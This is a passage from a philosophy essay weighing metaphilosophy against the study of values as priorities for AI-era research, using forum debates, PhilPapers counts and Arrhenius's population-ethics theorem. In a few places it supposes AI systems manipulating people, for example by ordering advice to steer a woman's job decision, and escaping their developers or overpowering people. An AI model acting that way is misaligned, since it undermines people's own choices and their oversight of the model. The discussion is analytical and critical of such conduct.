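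Jeffrey's theory is also very permissive. A commenter under one of Dai's short posts asked why he couldn't want to travel in a circle from San Jose to San Francisco to Berkeley and back. Theorists usually object that circular preferences are wasteful, but this objection applies only if he wanted to end up somewhere in particular. Jeffrey's theory can represent such a traveller by giving a high value to worlds that contain the round trip. It can represent almost any behaviour in the same way, so it explains little about what drives that behaviour.

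The other examples are harder to dismiss. Hume's claim that desire moves people and belief alone can't is about the driving engine, whether or not it is true. Some philosophers have examined the mechanism in more detail. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder drew on neuroscience to argue that wanting something consists in representing it as a reward, in a way that drives a certain kind of learning. That directly answers the question of what a desire is. So Benson-Tilsen exaggerates when he says that none of the literature addresses his question. He could more defensibly claim that philosophers have done little to explain how values survive large changes in a mind's concepts, or how far a theory based on humans would apply to other minds.

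His opponent in this part of the thread also remarked that people who claim philosophy has made no progress on a topic have usually read little of the literature. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had looked at work that grew out of Elizabeth Anscombe's study of intention, some Heidegger and Nietzsche, and the usual analytic material, but admitted that he had not put much effort into the search. He had read more than the remark implied, but his reading is weak support for a claim about the whole of philosophy.

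He is also in the awkward position of being confident that nobody has answered a question he can't yet state precisely. In *Ah Motiva 2* he defends the vagueness, arguing that an early definition of "value" would make the topic easier to analyse but would probably fix attention on a small part of it and prevent better concepts from developing. This often happens with new subjects. But the vagueness makes it hard for other people to tell whether a given philosopher has worked on the question or whether a new piece of work has made progress with it.

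### Mathematics and Darwin

The participant who objected that mathematics and logic had to come first called understanding values without them a "fabricated option", one that people can describe but that was never available. Benson-Tilsen answered that this might be true but that he didn't believe the participant *knew* it. He argued that people reach many important concepts without much mathematics, or with a different kind from that used to understand computers, and gave Darwin as an example.

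The history of evolutionary theory partly supports each side. Darwin found the main idea by observation and argument. But in 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that if children were a blend of their parents, a new advantage in one animal would halve in each generation as its descendants bred with ordinary animals, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten generations. Darwin had no satisfactory answer. Biologists found one only after accepting Mendel's discovery that inherited factors don't blend, and in the 1920s and 1930s they used a good deal of mathematics to show that natural selection could work with such factors. Similarly, earlier philosophers might have found the outline of a theory of values without being able to tell whether it was right.

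Darwin's example is useful to a philosopher choosing a subject now mainly because it shows how to begin. He spent years collecting detailed observations of pigeons, barnacles and much else, and the long list in *Human wanting* looks like a first attempt at a similar collection.

### How much he concedes to Dai

Benson-Tilsen also considers metaphilosophy neglected, and has complained to friends that philosophy, by which he means metaphilosophy, has "barely ever been tried". He describes it as a kind of communal yak-shaving, programmers' slang for working through a chain of preliminary tasks before doing the intended one. He wants people to keep at it until they reach concepts that any human would end up with. Such an effort might or might not produce Dai's explicit theory of philosophical reasoning.

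Benson-Tilsen therefore accepts Dai's premise that metaphilosophy is neglected and rejects only the premise that the philosophy of values is not. If both subjects are neglected, their histories give no reason to prefer either. A philosopher would have to choose by how much a solution would help, or by whether she could think of a promising first step. Benson-Tilsen doesn't answer Dai's claim that metaphilosophy would help with all other problems, so his reply removes only one of Dai's two reasons.

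The two projects may also be closer than the thread suggests. Dai thinks that philosophical reasoning lets people extend their ideas to unfamiliar situations in a principled way. Benson-Tilsen wants to know how a value can extend to situations that its holder had no concepts for. When a person decides whether her concern for animals should cover insects, she is both reasoning philosophically and extending a value. A good theory of how she does this might count as progress in either subject.

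### Parfit on the youth of ethics

Derek Parfit gave a separate reason to doubt that people have worked on values for very long. He closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that ethics can still progress because philosophers have not already said everything. Belief in God or in many gods, he wrote, had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely, and before the recent past very few atheists made ethics their life's work. He counted Hume and Henry Sidgwick among those few, and possibly the Buddha, Confucius and a few Greeks and Romans. After Sidgwick, most atheists who were professional moral philosophers worked on metaethics and did not ask which acts were right or which outcomes were good. By Parfit's reckoning, many people began to study non-religious ethics systematically only in about 1960. He concluded that the subject was at a very early stage and that high hopes for it were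 not irrational.

If Parfit is right, the lack of agreement in ethics is much weaker evidence of difficulty than Dai supposes. Suppose philosophers had a 1 per cent chance of settling a question in each year of serious work. They would almost certainly settle it within 2,500 years, so if it were still open after that, we would conclude that it was much harder than we had assumed. But after 24 years, the time between 1960 and Parfit's book, there would still be a 79 per cent chance that it was open. By 2026 that chance would have fallen to about 52 per cent, so the lack of agreement would be slightly stronger evidence of difficulty, though still weak.

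The obvious reply is that religious philosophers did much ethics that doesn't depend on God. Thomas Aquinas argued that a man may defend himself even if he foresees that his attacker will die, as long as he doesn't intend the death. Atheists still use and dispute this distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it. Plato asked whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or it is holy because they love it, and many readers have concluded that morality can't simply be whatever the gods command. Parfit can answer that faith still put some conclusions out of reach, and that people who expected God to make up for injustice in an afterlife had less reason to ask some questions about this life. That is plausible, but it would make the earlier work less useful, not worthless.

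Counting years may also understate the recent effort. A thousand philosophers working for forty years do more work than ten working for a thousand years. Since universities now employ far more moral philosophers than they once did, philosophers may have already found many of the easier ideas, even in a young subject.

Parfit's argument also applies to metaphilosophy. If religion discouraged people from questioning moral authority, it presumably discouraged some from questioning how anyone could know what is moral, and few people of any faith have made philosophical method their life's work. Dai could therefore accept everything Parfit wrote about ethics and still think metaphilosophy has had less attention. He would only have to be less confident that progress on values is hard.

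Parfit and Benson-Tilsen also recommend different work. Parfit wanted more people to ask which outcomes are good and which acts are right. Benson-Tilsen thinks philosophers have discussed such questions at length while overlooking what values are. The participant who defended the literature on desire was closer to Parfit here. He argued that even if a superintelligent AI did what its operators intended, they would probably need to know which ethics to give it before they could ask it to build an AI with good values of its own. They would need answers to problems like the repugnant conclusion, or why it seems wrong to create a miserable person but not to refrain from creating a happy one. A complete theory of what drives a mind would not give them those answers, though they might need one to be sure that the AI had really adopted the ethics they chose.

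## The case against putting either first

Some people who share Dai's interest in metaphilosophy, or who agree that a good future depends on hard questions about values, still wouldn't start with either subject. They think people learn about method while working on something more particular, or that most of these questions can wait, or that philosophy is only one of several things a good future needs.

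### Philosophy without feedback

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, is evidently the commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who called the subject hopelessly broad. Dai names Leahy among the people he means to answer, and a later participant in the exchange calls the commenter Connor. Leahy wrote that he had a deep interest in metaphilosophy and had gone through a similar series of increasingly general questions, but turned back when he decided that most of the higher levels were "abstract, confusing nonsense".

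Leahy thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking their reasoning against the world. Physicists build particle accelerators to do this, and he thinks someone who wants to know why people do things should start a company, build an institution or debate in public, and learn from the failures. He said doing so had taught him more, even about his own values, than reading and thinking could have in the same time.

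Dai found this hard to make sense of, and asked which philosophical questions a company would help with and who had ever made progress that way. Leahy answered that it was stranger to think anyone could make progress without such feedback, but he gave no historical example. His advice seems most useful for the question of what drives a mind, which is partly empirical. A founder may learn a great deal about what her employees want, but she can't learn from running a company whether to accept the repugnant conclusion.

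He also proposed a test. Anyone who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to invent new sciences very quickly, persuade billionaires and build organisations that last for generations. New sciences would be impressive evidence, but persuading billionaires would be weaker evidence because a gifted fraud can do it too.

Another commenter put the point about feedback more carefully, arguing that people learn rules of thumb in areas where they get feedback, then apply those rules to questions where they don't. This fails more often than it works, and the errors grow as a philosopher moves further from what anyone has tested. Dai replied that this didn't match his own work on probability and decision theory, and asked which rules he could have borrowed.

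The commenter suggested the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance that it won't. He will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't, so he spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. The idea came from real betting, and philosophers now use it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The commenter's other example was Socrates's argument that virtue is probably the same in men and women because strength and health are.

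The betting argument still has many defenders, while the analogy with strength is weak. Both arguments came from ordinary experience, so their origin doesn't explain why one is better than the other, which is one of Dai's questions.

A third commenter argued that nobody has to settle questions of method before doing philosophy. Anyone trying to solve metaphilosophy would have to rely on a method that nobody has yet justified, so they might as well use it on the problem they care about. The commenter's own informal standard was that a good answer seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. Someone objected that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers disagree.

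Another suggestion is that philosophers could put neither subject first and instead improve their methods and their ethics in turn, much as programmers use a crude compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, to build a better one. The analogy is attractive but imperfect, because programmers can test a new compiler by checking whether their programs still work, whereas philosophers would have to judge each new version of their method with the old one.

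### If there is no correct method

Leahy also thought there might be no right way to do philosophy, just as there might be no right preferences. He contrasted this with computation. In the 1930s, several mathematicians tried to define calculation by following rules. Their definitions looked very different but all turned out to pick out the same functions, which is good evidence that the mathematicians had found something real. Nothing similar has happened with philosophical method.

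Dai had himself considered the possibility that there is no correct philosophical method, and wished more people would study it. Another participant argued that the lack of one would make metaphilosophy more urgent. A sufficiently intelligent AI may find the correct method if there is one, but otherwise people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand important questions to systems smarter than they are. Leahy conceded that this was not unreasonable.

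Another commenter noted that a powerful mind could have almost any goals unless somebody deliberately gave it particular ones. He suggested that the same could be true of its initial probabilities and its way of making decisions. An AI might then be clever and consistent but still do philosophy in a way that its makers would reject.

This is a good reply to Leahy, but it doesn't follow that people must do all the work themselves. A client can leave most decisions to a decorator who has learned her taste, even though there is no correct choice of wallpaper. People could perhaps leave much of their philosophy to an AI that had learned how they reason, as long as they could tell that it was following their reasoning.

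The reply is also awkward for Dai, because if there is no correct method, nobody can make the breakthrough he hopes everyone would recognise as correct. People could still agree on a method, but only in roughly the way they agree on a constitution.

### Urgency

Leahy's main practical objection was that humanity might soon go extinct. Writing in 2023, he called metaphilosophy important but less urgent than regulation and AI safety, and said that any really good future requires people to survive the next five years. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies may use to train AI, which would also leave more time for philosophy. Meanwhile, he thought ordinary decent values would prevent most of the worst outcomes, as long as people aimed at a good enough future and didn't try to maximise the good.

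Dai answered that extinction isn't the worst thing that could happen. From a selfish point of view, he was somewhat more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run with AI that was safe only in a narrow technical sense. He also pointed out that campaigners for a pause mostly argue that AI systems might deceive or overpower people. If governments agree to a pause for this reason, they will presumably end it when someone appears to have solved that problem, and the sooner this happens, the less time there is for anything else, including metaphilosophy. Leahy accepted that the time would be limited but expected it to be useful.

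They also disagreed about what keeps people from doing the right thing. Leahy complained that even philosophically minded communities fail at basic morality, since their members work for organisations that he thinks endanger everyone. Dai said that what people lacked was better arguments on such questions. He has a point, because someone who joins an AI company in the hope of making it safer usually believes she is doing the right thing. But whether she is right depends mostly on how much influence she will have and what the company would do without her, and a theory of philosophical reasoning would help only a little in finding that out.

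### Uncertainty and indecision

Another commenter, apparently Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays defending moral anti-realism, agreed with Dai that AI systems may exploit or worsen people's weaknesses in philosophical reasoning. Gloor wanted more work on this danger, but he thought Dai overestimated the difficulty of metaphilosophy, perhaps by mistaking indecision for uncertainty.

Suppose a traveller at a fork doesn't know which road leads to the town. She is uncertain, and a map would help her. If she knows that one road leads to the town and the other to the sea, and likes both, she may hesitate just as long, but a map is no use to her because she has to choose between them.

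Gloor suspected that Dai was in the same position with respect to two ways of doing philosophy. Some philosophers, whom Gloor associated with Oxford, rely on ideas such as objective reasons and objective right and wrong, which he thought would always be obscure. Gloor followed Wittgenstein and thought philosophers should set out clearly which questions people could ask and how they could reason about each. In his view, no further fact determines which approach is correct, and a person has to pick one. He believed that almost all the prominent alignment researchers among effective altruists reason as he does, and he expected to be satisfied with an AI's philosophy if those researchers labelled its training data and solved alignment.

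Gloor's starting point is close to that of Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which also begins with the idea that philosophers try to answer confusing questions. But Dai hasn't ruled out objective answers. If there are objective reasons, a person who decides to do without them has made a mistake. So someone who doesn't know whether there are any can't get rid of that uncertainty by deciding to do without them. Gloor's diagnosis is convincing only to those who already agree with him about objective reasons.

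### Carlsmith on what can wait

Joe Carlsmith makes a more detailed case for delay in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He is a philosopher at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Like Dai, he thinks people use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and he expects AI systems will often have to do this. He also thinks a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, metaethics, decision theory and which beings matter morally.

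Carlsmith denies that anyone has to find these answers now, or to "meta-solve" the questions, which means being confident about what a solution would look like or what procedure would lead to one. In his view, people need to take the next few steps well, but they have never known the whole path. This view directly opposes Dai's project, since a procedure for solving such questions is much of what Dai hopes to get from metaphilosophy.

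Carlsmith's main reason is that people can live with most philosophical mistakes. They often misjudge whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person. These errors can do great harm, but they ruin the future only if they put humanity permanently on the wrong path. People also don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or escape from its developers. He would therefore begin with AI systems that reliably avoid such behaviour, use them for work that requires little philosophical subtlety, and later get their help with the questions that require more.

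He adds that what makes a case strange often makes it matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a simple computer simulation is alive, but the pattern lacks most of what she values in living things. This is true of the pattern but not of every strange case. A mind running on a computer would be a very unusual person, but if it could suffer, being unusual would not make its suffering matter less.

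### Methods that may be particular to humans

The essay's title refers to "human-like" philosophy because Carlsmith doubts that there is always a correct kind. For example, he suspects that there is no single right way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. People may still prefer one way because it is theirs, even if they can't describe it.

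Carlsmith thinks all rational beings are more likely to converge on similar methods in mathematics and science than on the same way of reflecting on ethics. Teaching an AI to do ethics may therefore be more like raising it in a culture than like teaching it chemistry. He allows that there may be an objectively correct method. But he expects some philosophy outside ethics to depend on human habits too, for example when people decide whether to keep an old concept after scientists change their picture of the world.

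If Carlsmith is right, a theory of how people reflect on ethics may be just as untidy as a theory of their values, which would weaken one of Dai's reasons for thinking that metaphilosophy is the easier subject.

A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* warned against defining human-like philosophy partly by reflective equilibrium, pointing to philosophers who reject the method, such as Peter Singer. Carlsmith had called the method only typical of human-like philosophy, but anyone who trains an AI to reason as humans do still has to decide which humans to use as examples. Carlsmith treats this as the same problem as whose wishes an AI should follow, and he doesn't try to settle it.

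Another critic, evidently Dai since he cites Dai's essays as his own, thought this a serious gap. He argued that people disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers seem to have only three options, and he found none of them acceptable. They could impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, have AI systems reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or have them reproduce some compromise. Gloor could reply that the disagreement doesn't prove anyone wrong, because people may have chosen different approaches, but the developers' satisfaction with their own choice would hardly reassure a devout Catholic.

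The same critic objected to the plan of waiting because AI systems might overtake humans in most fields while their philosophy remained poor or distorted, and by then it could be too late to stop. He later added that the systems might recognise this weakness and see why it called for a pause, but he doubted they would by default. How serious this danger is depends mostly on how well AI systems can learn philosophy.

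### Why manipulation can't wait

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks that if AI systems systematically manipulated people, it would be an existential catastrophe, a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Yet philosophers have a poor understanding of what separates manipulation from legitimate influence. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but it may be hard to tell whether an emotional speech is.

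An advanced AI would face much harder cases, because it could predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to leave her job, and it can foresee that she will stay if it mentions her pension first and resign if it mentions her unhappiness first. It has to choose some order. It could ask her which would be fair, but its wording of that question might determine her answer too. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for any human to understand. The AI would then have to extend the idea of manipulation to these cases by itself, in a way that people would endorse if they could follow it.

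Research on manipulation can't wait until AI systems can help, because those systems could manipulate the researchers. Carlsmith mentions several other questions that might have permanent consequences, including honesty, how AI systems should act in conflicts, and early decisions about settling space. He thinks it may be possible to postpone some, such as space policy, but worries that manipulation is more urgent.

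Carlsmith's exception doesn't commit him to Dai's view that defending against manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy. A philosopher doesn't need a general theory of philosophical reasoning to make progress on when it is fair to appeal to someone's emotions. She would need to know something about what makes an argument good and what makes a choice a person's own, so she would draw on both metaphilosophy and the philosophy of values. One reader objected that a world in which AI systems faced such dilemmas would already be absurdly dangerous. That could be a reason not to build the systems, but if people build them anyway, the question will still need an answer.

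### Narrow aims and mixed portfolios

In a LessWrong thread in mid-2026, one commenter argued that metaphilosophers should aim at something far narrower than solving every problem. They thought Wei Dai's goal was either impossible or, in most cases, out of reach without superintelligent AI. They also thought Dai might use the lack of a solution to justify costly policies such as a pause, without showing why anyone needs the solution. In a similar complaint to Dai, which appears in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, the user Noosphere89 had written that philosophers tend to attack problems in far too much generality and without doing experiments.

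The commenter in the 2026 thread thought that people could secure perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the future's value through philosophy and politics together, much more easily than they could secure all of it. Philosophers who found the right answers would still have to convince everyone else. Politics should come first if making AI safe proves very hard, and people should work on a mixture of philosophy and politics if it proves easy.

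Much of the commenter's optimism came from moral trade, in which people with different moral views each give up something they care less about for something they care about more. Suppose two groups control equal shares of a galaxy. One wants a single planet left wild, and the other wants as many happy people as possible. If they leave the planet alone and use nearly everything else for people, both get almost all they want. The commenter was also hopeful about moral public goods, things many people value a little but nobody would pay for alone.

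Trade works much less well if both groups have unlimited wants. If one group wants as many happy people as possible and the other wants as much art as possible, every star one uses is lost to the other, and an equal division gives each only half of what it could have had. The commenter expected that too many people would have unlimited wants for trade to satisfy everyone. The commenter's figure of 80 to 90 per cent is a guess.

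A deeper problem with relying on trade is that people bargain for what they already want. If none of the parties cares about some kind of being that can suffer, no bargain will protect it. If an AI has manipulated the parties, they will bargain skilfully for things they shouldn't want. Dai's concern is largely that people may be wrong about what to want, and bargaining can't correct that.

The commenter on the other side of the thread agreed that most people should work on problems that look tractable, but wanted some work on metaphilosophy too, and asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many. Saying that existing plans already cover the danger does little to reassure metaphilosophers, who suspect that people may be judging those plans by the wrong standards.

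The same suspicion is a reason not to narrow the subject too early. For example, suppose a researcher studied only how to make AI systems give answers that philosophers approve of. She would never question the assumption that most needed checking, which is that philosophers' approval is a good standard.

The advocate of narrower aims accepted the portfolio and said that Forethought was already doing some metaphilosophy under the name of AI strategy. The other commenter said that Dai meant something else by "metaphilosophy", and also disliked the term, partly because it covers so many past thinkers.

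By this point the disagreement was mainly about how much metaphilosophy to do and how broadly to define it. The case for a first researcher is much stronger than the case for a hundredth. But people could be judging almost any neglected subject by the wrong standards, including many that deserve their neglect. A funder would reasonably want some sign that metaphilosophy could expose a mistake in the existing plans before paying even one person to work on it.

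## How much work each field has had and what it has produced

Dai gave no figures for his claim that philosophers have worked much less on metaphilosophy than on values. Nobody can measure 2,500 years of work, but there are usable figures for recent decades. PhilPapers is an online bibliography of philosophy whose volunteer editors sort works by subject. Its *Categories and Editors*, in a copy from November 2025, shows 11,490 works under metaphilosophy, 18,500 under metaethics and 48,453 under normative ethics. That is about 1.6 works on metaethics and 4.2 on normative ethics for every work on metaphilosophy. Earlier counts come from a copy of the PhilPapers front page from about November 2021, a weaker source because the copy is on an unofficial mirror.

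Respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey named the areas they specialised in, so it is possible to count people as well. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report inviting 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, of whom 1,785 completed the survey. Many named more than one area.

| Field | Works on PhilPapers, about November 2021 | Works on PhilPapers, November 2025 | Specialists among 2020 survey respondents |
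|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphilosophy | 8,505 | 11,490 | 78 |
| Metaethics | 14,862 | 18,500 | 228 |
| Normative ethics | 38,474 | 48,453 | 358 |
| Epistemology | 43,831 | 53,438 | 407 |

The survey has 4.6 specialists in normative ethics, and 2.9 in metaethics, for each specialist in metaphilosophy. It probably understates the gap. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers who publish mainly in metaphysics and epistemology made up 1.54 times as large a share of respondents as of the people invited. For those who publish mainly on value, the figure was 0.89. PhilPapers places metaphilosophy under metaphysics and epistemology. If metaphilosophers responded at the same rate as the rest of that group, the true ratio of normative ethicists to metaphilosophers was nearer 8 to 1.

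Metaphilosophy may be catching up slowly. Its count on PhilPapers grew by 35 per cent in the four years, compared with 26 per cent for normative ethics and 24 per cent for metaethics. Some of this growth will be older work that editors recently added or moved. The site still gained more than three works on normative ethics for each one on metaphilosophy.

### What counts as metaphilosophy

These ratios depend heavily on how the editors classify works. Cath (2011) describes metaphilosophy as a field that is not well established and lacks clear boundaries, although analytic philosophers have recently written a great deal about their own methods.

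Many famous philosophers wrote about method long before it had a category. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks for a definition and then tests it with counterexamples. Kant asked why metaphysicians kept starting again while mathematicians and physicists made steady progress. Hegel had a theory of how one philosophical position develops out of the failure of another. The American pragmatists offered a procedure for getting rid of empty disputes. William James illustrated it with some campers who argued about whether a man goes round a squirrel if he walks around a tree while the squirrel, clinging to the trunk, keeps moving to stay on the opposite side. James answered that it depends on what they mean in practice by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if they mean passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if they mean passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

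PhilPapers has 23,022 works on Plato, 34,579 on Kant and 10,138 on Hegel, which together is slightly more than it has on normative ethics and metaethics combined. Only a small part of this literature is about philosophical method, and much of the rest is about ethics, since Plato and Kant are two of the most important moral philosophers. But if even a tenth of this literature is about method, the count for metaphilosophy should be more than 50% larger.

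Epistemology is also hard to classify. Epistemologists who ask when intuitions justify a belief are studying something philosophers constantly rely on, but those who ask how people learn from testimony mostly aren't. If all of epistemology counted as metaphilosophy, the two sides would have almost equal numbers of works. Metaethics could also be moved from the philosophy of values to metaphilosophy. Dai already counts the question of how people should reason about values as metaphilosophy, and if all of metaethics were counted there too, there would be only 1.6 works on normative ethics for each work on method.

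Other ways of counting widen the gap. More than a quarter of the works under metaphilosophy are experimental philosophy, in which researchers survey people's judgements about philosophical cases. If these works are excluded, normative ethics has about six times as many works as metaphilosophy. PhilPapers' much broader value theory heading, which includes applied ethics, politics, law and aesthetics, has sixty times as many works as metaphilosophy. Dai's remark that people outside universities constantly discuss values suggests he had something this broad in mind.

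The counts are least useful for Benson-Tilsen's question of what drives a mind, because no category corresponds to it. The nearest are probably moral psychology, with 19,547 works, and the philosophy of action, with 32,198. The editors also count most or all of the moral psychology works under normative ethics. Each category is larger than metaphilosophy, which has 11,490 works. Benson-Tilsen could reply that hardly any of the work in the two larger categories deals with minds very different from a human's, just as Dai could say that hardly any of the work on metaphilosophy attempts what he means by the term.

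An academic philosopher, evidently Simon Goldstein, told Dai that metaphilosophy was a flourishing subfield. They were discussing whether philosophers underestimate how hard philosophy is, and Dai asked him whether he knew of anyone who had switched to metaphilosophy after becoming convinced that their earlier problems were too hard.

Goldstein knew of no specific case, but he said people quite commonly take up metaethics because they are frustrated with normative ethics. Another academic philosopher said that few people switch entirely, but that many become more interested in the methods of their own subfield as they gain experience and notice where it isn't progressing. For that reason, this philosopher had recently written a paper on method in the philosophy of mathematical practice.

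Dai found this surprising. Metaethicists have also failed to solve their problems for centuries, so he would expect a steady stream of them to move on to metaphilosophy. The answers support his view that very few people work on philosophical reasoning as a whole. But they also suggest that a good deal of work on method is scattered across other fields, where PhilPapers' categories and the survey would miss it. For example, a paper on how to study mathematical practice may well be categorized under the philosophy of mathematics.

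Dai is therefore right that values have had more attention than metaphilosophy, on any reasonable classification. In recent decades, values have probably had two to ten times as much academic work. The gap is much larger if metaphilosophy includes only attempts at a general theory of philosophical reasoning, but a fair comparison would then be with an equally narrow question about values.

### An established result about values

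Some of the work on values has produced results that nobody seriously disputes. One comes from population ethics, the part of axiology that compares populations of different sizes. Parfit hoped to find a theory that would avoid the repugnant conclusion without implying something just as bad. Since about 2000 the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that no theory can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. One of the simpler theorems uses four:

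- **Dominance addition.** If everyone who already exists becomes better off, and extra people with lives worth living come into existence too, the result is no worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough people live at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone, including the well-off, to live at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, it is the better population.
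- **Quality.** There is some population of very well-off people that is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Anyone who accepts the quality condition rejects the repugnant conclusion. The proof shows that the quality condition is inconsistent with the other three conditions taken together. Suppose that a life with a welfare of 100 is excellent and that a life with a welfare from 1 to 3 is barely worth living.

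1. Start with a million people at 100.
2. Raise them all to 101, and add 199 million people at 1. By dominance addition, this is at least as good as the starting population.
3. Now put all 200 million people at 2. The million lose a great deal, but everyone else doubles their welfare, the total rises from 300 million to 400 million, and nobody is worse off than anyone else. Suppose that 199 million is a large enough number for inequality aversion to apply. This population is then at least as good as the one in step 2.
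4. Finally, raise everyone to 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better than the population in step 3.

So 200 million people with lives barely worth living are better than a million with excellent lives. Anyone who thinks 199 million extra people are too few for the third step can use a larger number, because inequality aversion implies that some number is large enough. The same argument works for any starting population, however large and well off, so no population can meet the quality condition.

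The argument also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, reject transitivity.

Everyone else has to give up one of the four conditions. People who judge populations by total welfare give up quality and accept the repugnant conclusion. People who judge them by average welfare give up dominance addition, since the average falls from 100 to 1.5 in step 2. People who think no number of slightly better lives can make up for the loss of the best things in life give up inequality aversion. Arrhenius later proved similar theorems from weaker conditions, so finding one of these four a little too strong doesn't help much.

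The theorem shows that no theory of the kind Parfit hoped for can satisfy all of these conditions. It doesn't show which population is better, but it changed what philosophers could reasonably look for, and some have since reconsidered how much weight to give the repugnant conclusion. In 2021 a group of 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, argued that a theory of population ethics can be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, though they disagreed about which theory is correct.

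A philosopher choosing which condition to give up has to decide how far to trust her judgement that the repugnant conclusion is unacceptable. This is partly a question about method, and experimental philosophers have tried to make progress on such questions.

### An established result about method

Experimental philosophers ask whether people share the judgements that philosophers use as evidence, and whether these judgements vary with things that shouldn't matter. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students of East Asian descent were much more likely than students of European descent to attribute knowledge in a case like the stopped clock. If that had been right, it would have been a strong reason to doubt such judgements as evidence about knowledge. But later researchers failed to find the difference, and in a large study in Brazil, India,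 Japan and the United States, most people in each country agreed with the philosophers.

Experimental philosophy studies have replicated at a high rate. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018), Florian Cova and colleagues chose 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015 as a representative sample. Twenty research teams in eight countries repeated them, usually with more participants than the original studies, and about 70 per cent replicated successfully. By comparison, when psychologists repeated 100 studies from their own field a few years earlier, only 36 per cent of the replications gave a statistically significant result.

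Cova and colleagues gave good evidence that most published findings about people's judgements are real. This doesn't show that the judgements are correct, because people in every country could share the same mistake. A philosopher who wants to know whether her own judgements are reliable still needs to argue for an answer from the experimental findings.

The argument is easiest to make when a judgement varies with something clearly irrelevant. Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers about two cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Among respondents who refused to push the man and gave a definite answer about the side track, 84 per cent would turn the trolley if they answered the side-track question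 first, but only 67 per cent if they answered the footbridge question first. The order of the questions can't affect whether it is right to turn the trolley, so something irrelevant must have influenced some of these philosophers.

This is a reason to be cautious about relying on judgements about trolleys. But Bourget and Chalmers also tested every other pair of questions for order effects, and only one of these many comparisons stood out. They had not predicted it, saw no obvious connection between the two questions, and left open whether it was due to chance. Philosophers' answers may usually be more stable than the trolley cases suggest.

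It is hard to name a result about method as secure and general as Arrhenius's theorem. But far fewer people have worked on metaphilosophy, so this doesn't show that metaphilosophers are less productive. If ethics has had five times as much effort, we would expect it to have about five times as many good results even if the two subjects were equally hard, but nobody has counted the results in either field.

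### How far philosophers agree

Agreement is another possible measure of what a field has produced, and normative ethics has little of it. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 31 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong; 32 per cent towards deontology, which holds that people have some duties whatever the consequences; and 37 per cent towards virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person. Some chose more than one.

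They agreed more on particular moral questions. 82 per cent thought that abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent thought that capital punishment is impermissible. About 77 per cent would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. Moral philosophy may not have produced this agreement, because other people of similar education may hold the same opinions.

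In metaethics, 62 per cent favoured moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism, but the realists disagreed about what kind of facts moral facts are. On a more detailed question, 32 per cent chose a form of realism on which moral facts are natural facts, and 27 per cent chose a form on which they aren't. Another 21 per cent chose constructivism, which roughly holds that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions.

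Bourget and Chalmers asked which philosophical methods were the most useful or important, and respondents judged each one separately. About 71 per cent accepted conceptual analysis, the attempt to say exactly what a concept such as knowledge involves. Sixty per cent accepted empirical philosophy and 56 per cent formal philosophy. Half accepted philosophy based on intuitions, while 29 per cent rejected it. Experimental philosophy was the only method that more people rejected (36 per cent) than accepted (33 per cent), although Cova and colleagues had published their reassuring result two years earlier. Bourget and Chalmers also asked about naturalism in metaphilosophy, roughly the view that philosophy is continuous with science, and found 50 per cent in favour and 31 per cent against.

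These figures don't support Dai's hope that people will agree more readily about method than about morals, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. Dai expects agreement to follow a breakthrough, and the respondents could only judge existing methods.

Bourget and Chalmers had asked some of the same questions in a 2009 survey. To compare the two surveys, they used similar departments and counted only people who chose a single option. Support for moral realism rose from 56.4 to 59.9 per cent. At that rate, it would take almost a century for nine philosophers in ten to be realists. Deontology fell from 25.9 to 22.5 per cent and consequentialism from 23.6 to 21.3, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2. In metaphilosophy, naturalism fell from 49.8 to 43.2 per cent and non-naturalism from 25.9 to 22.7. These joint falls may not mean much, because the 2020 survey made it easier to choose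 several options.

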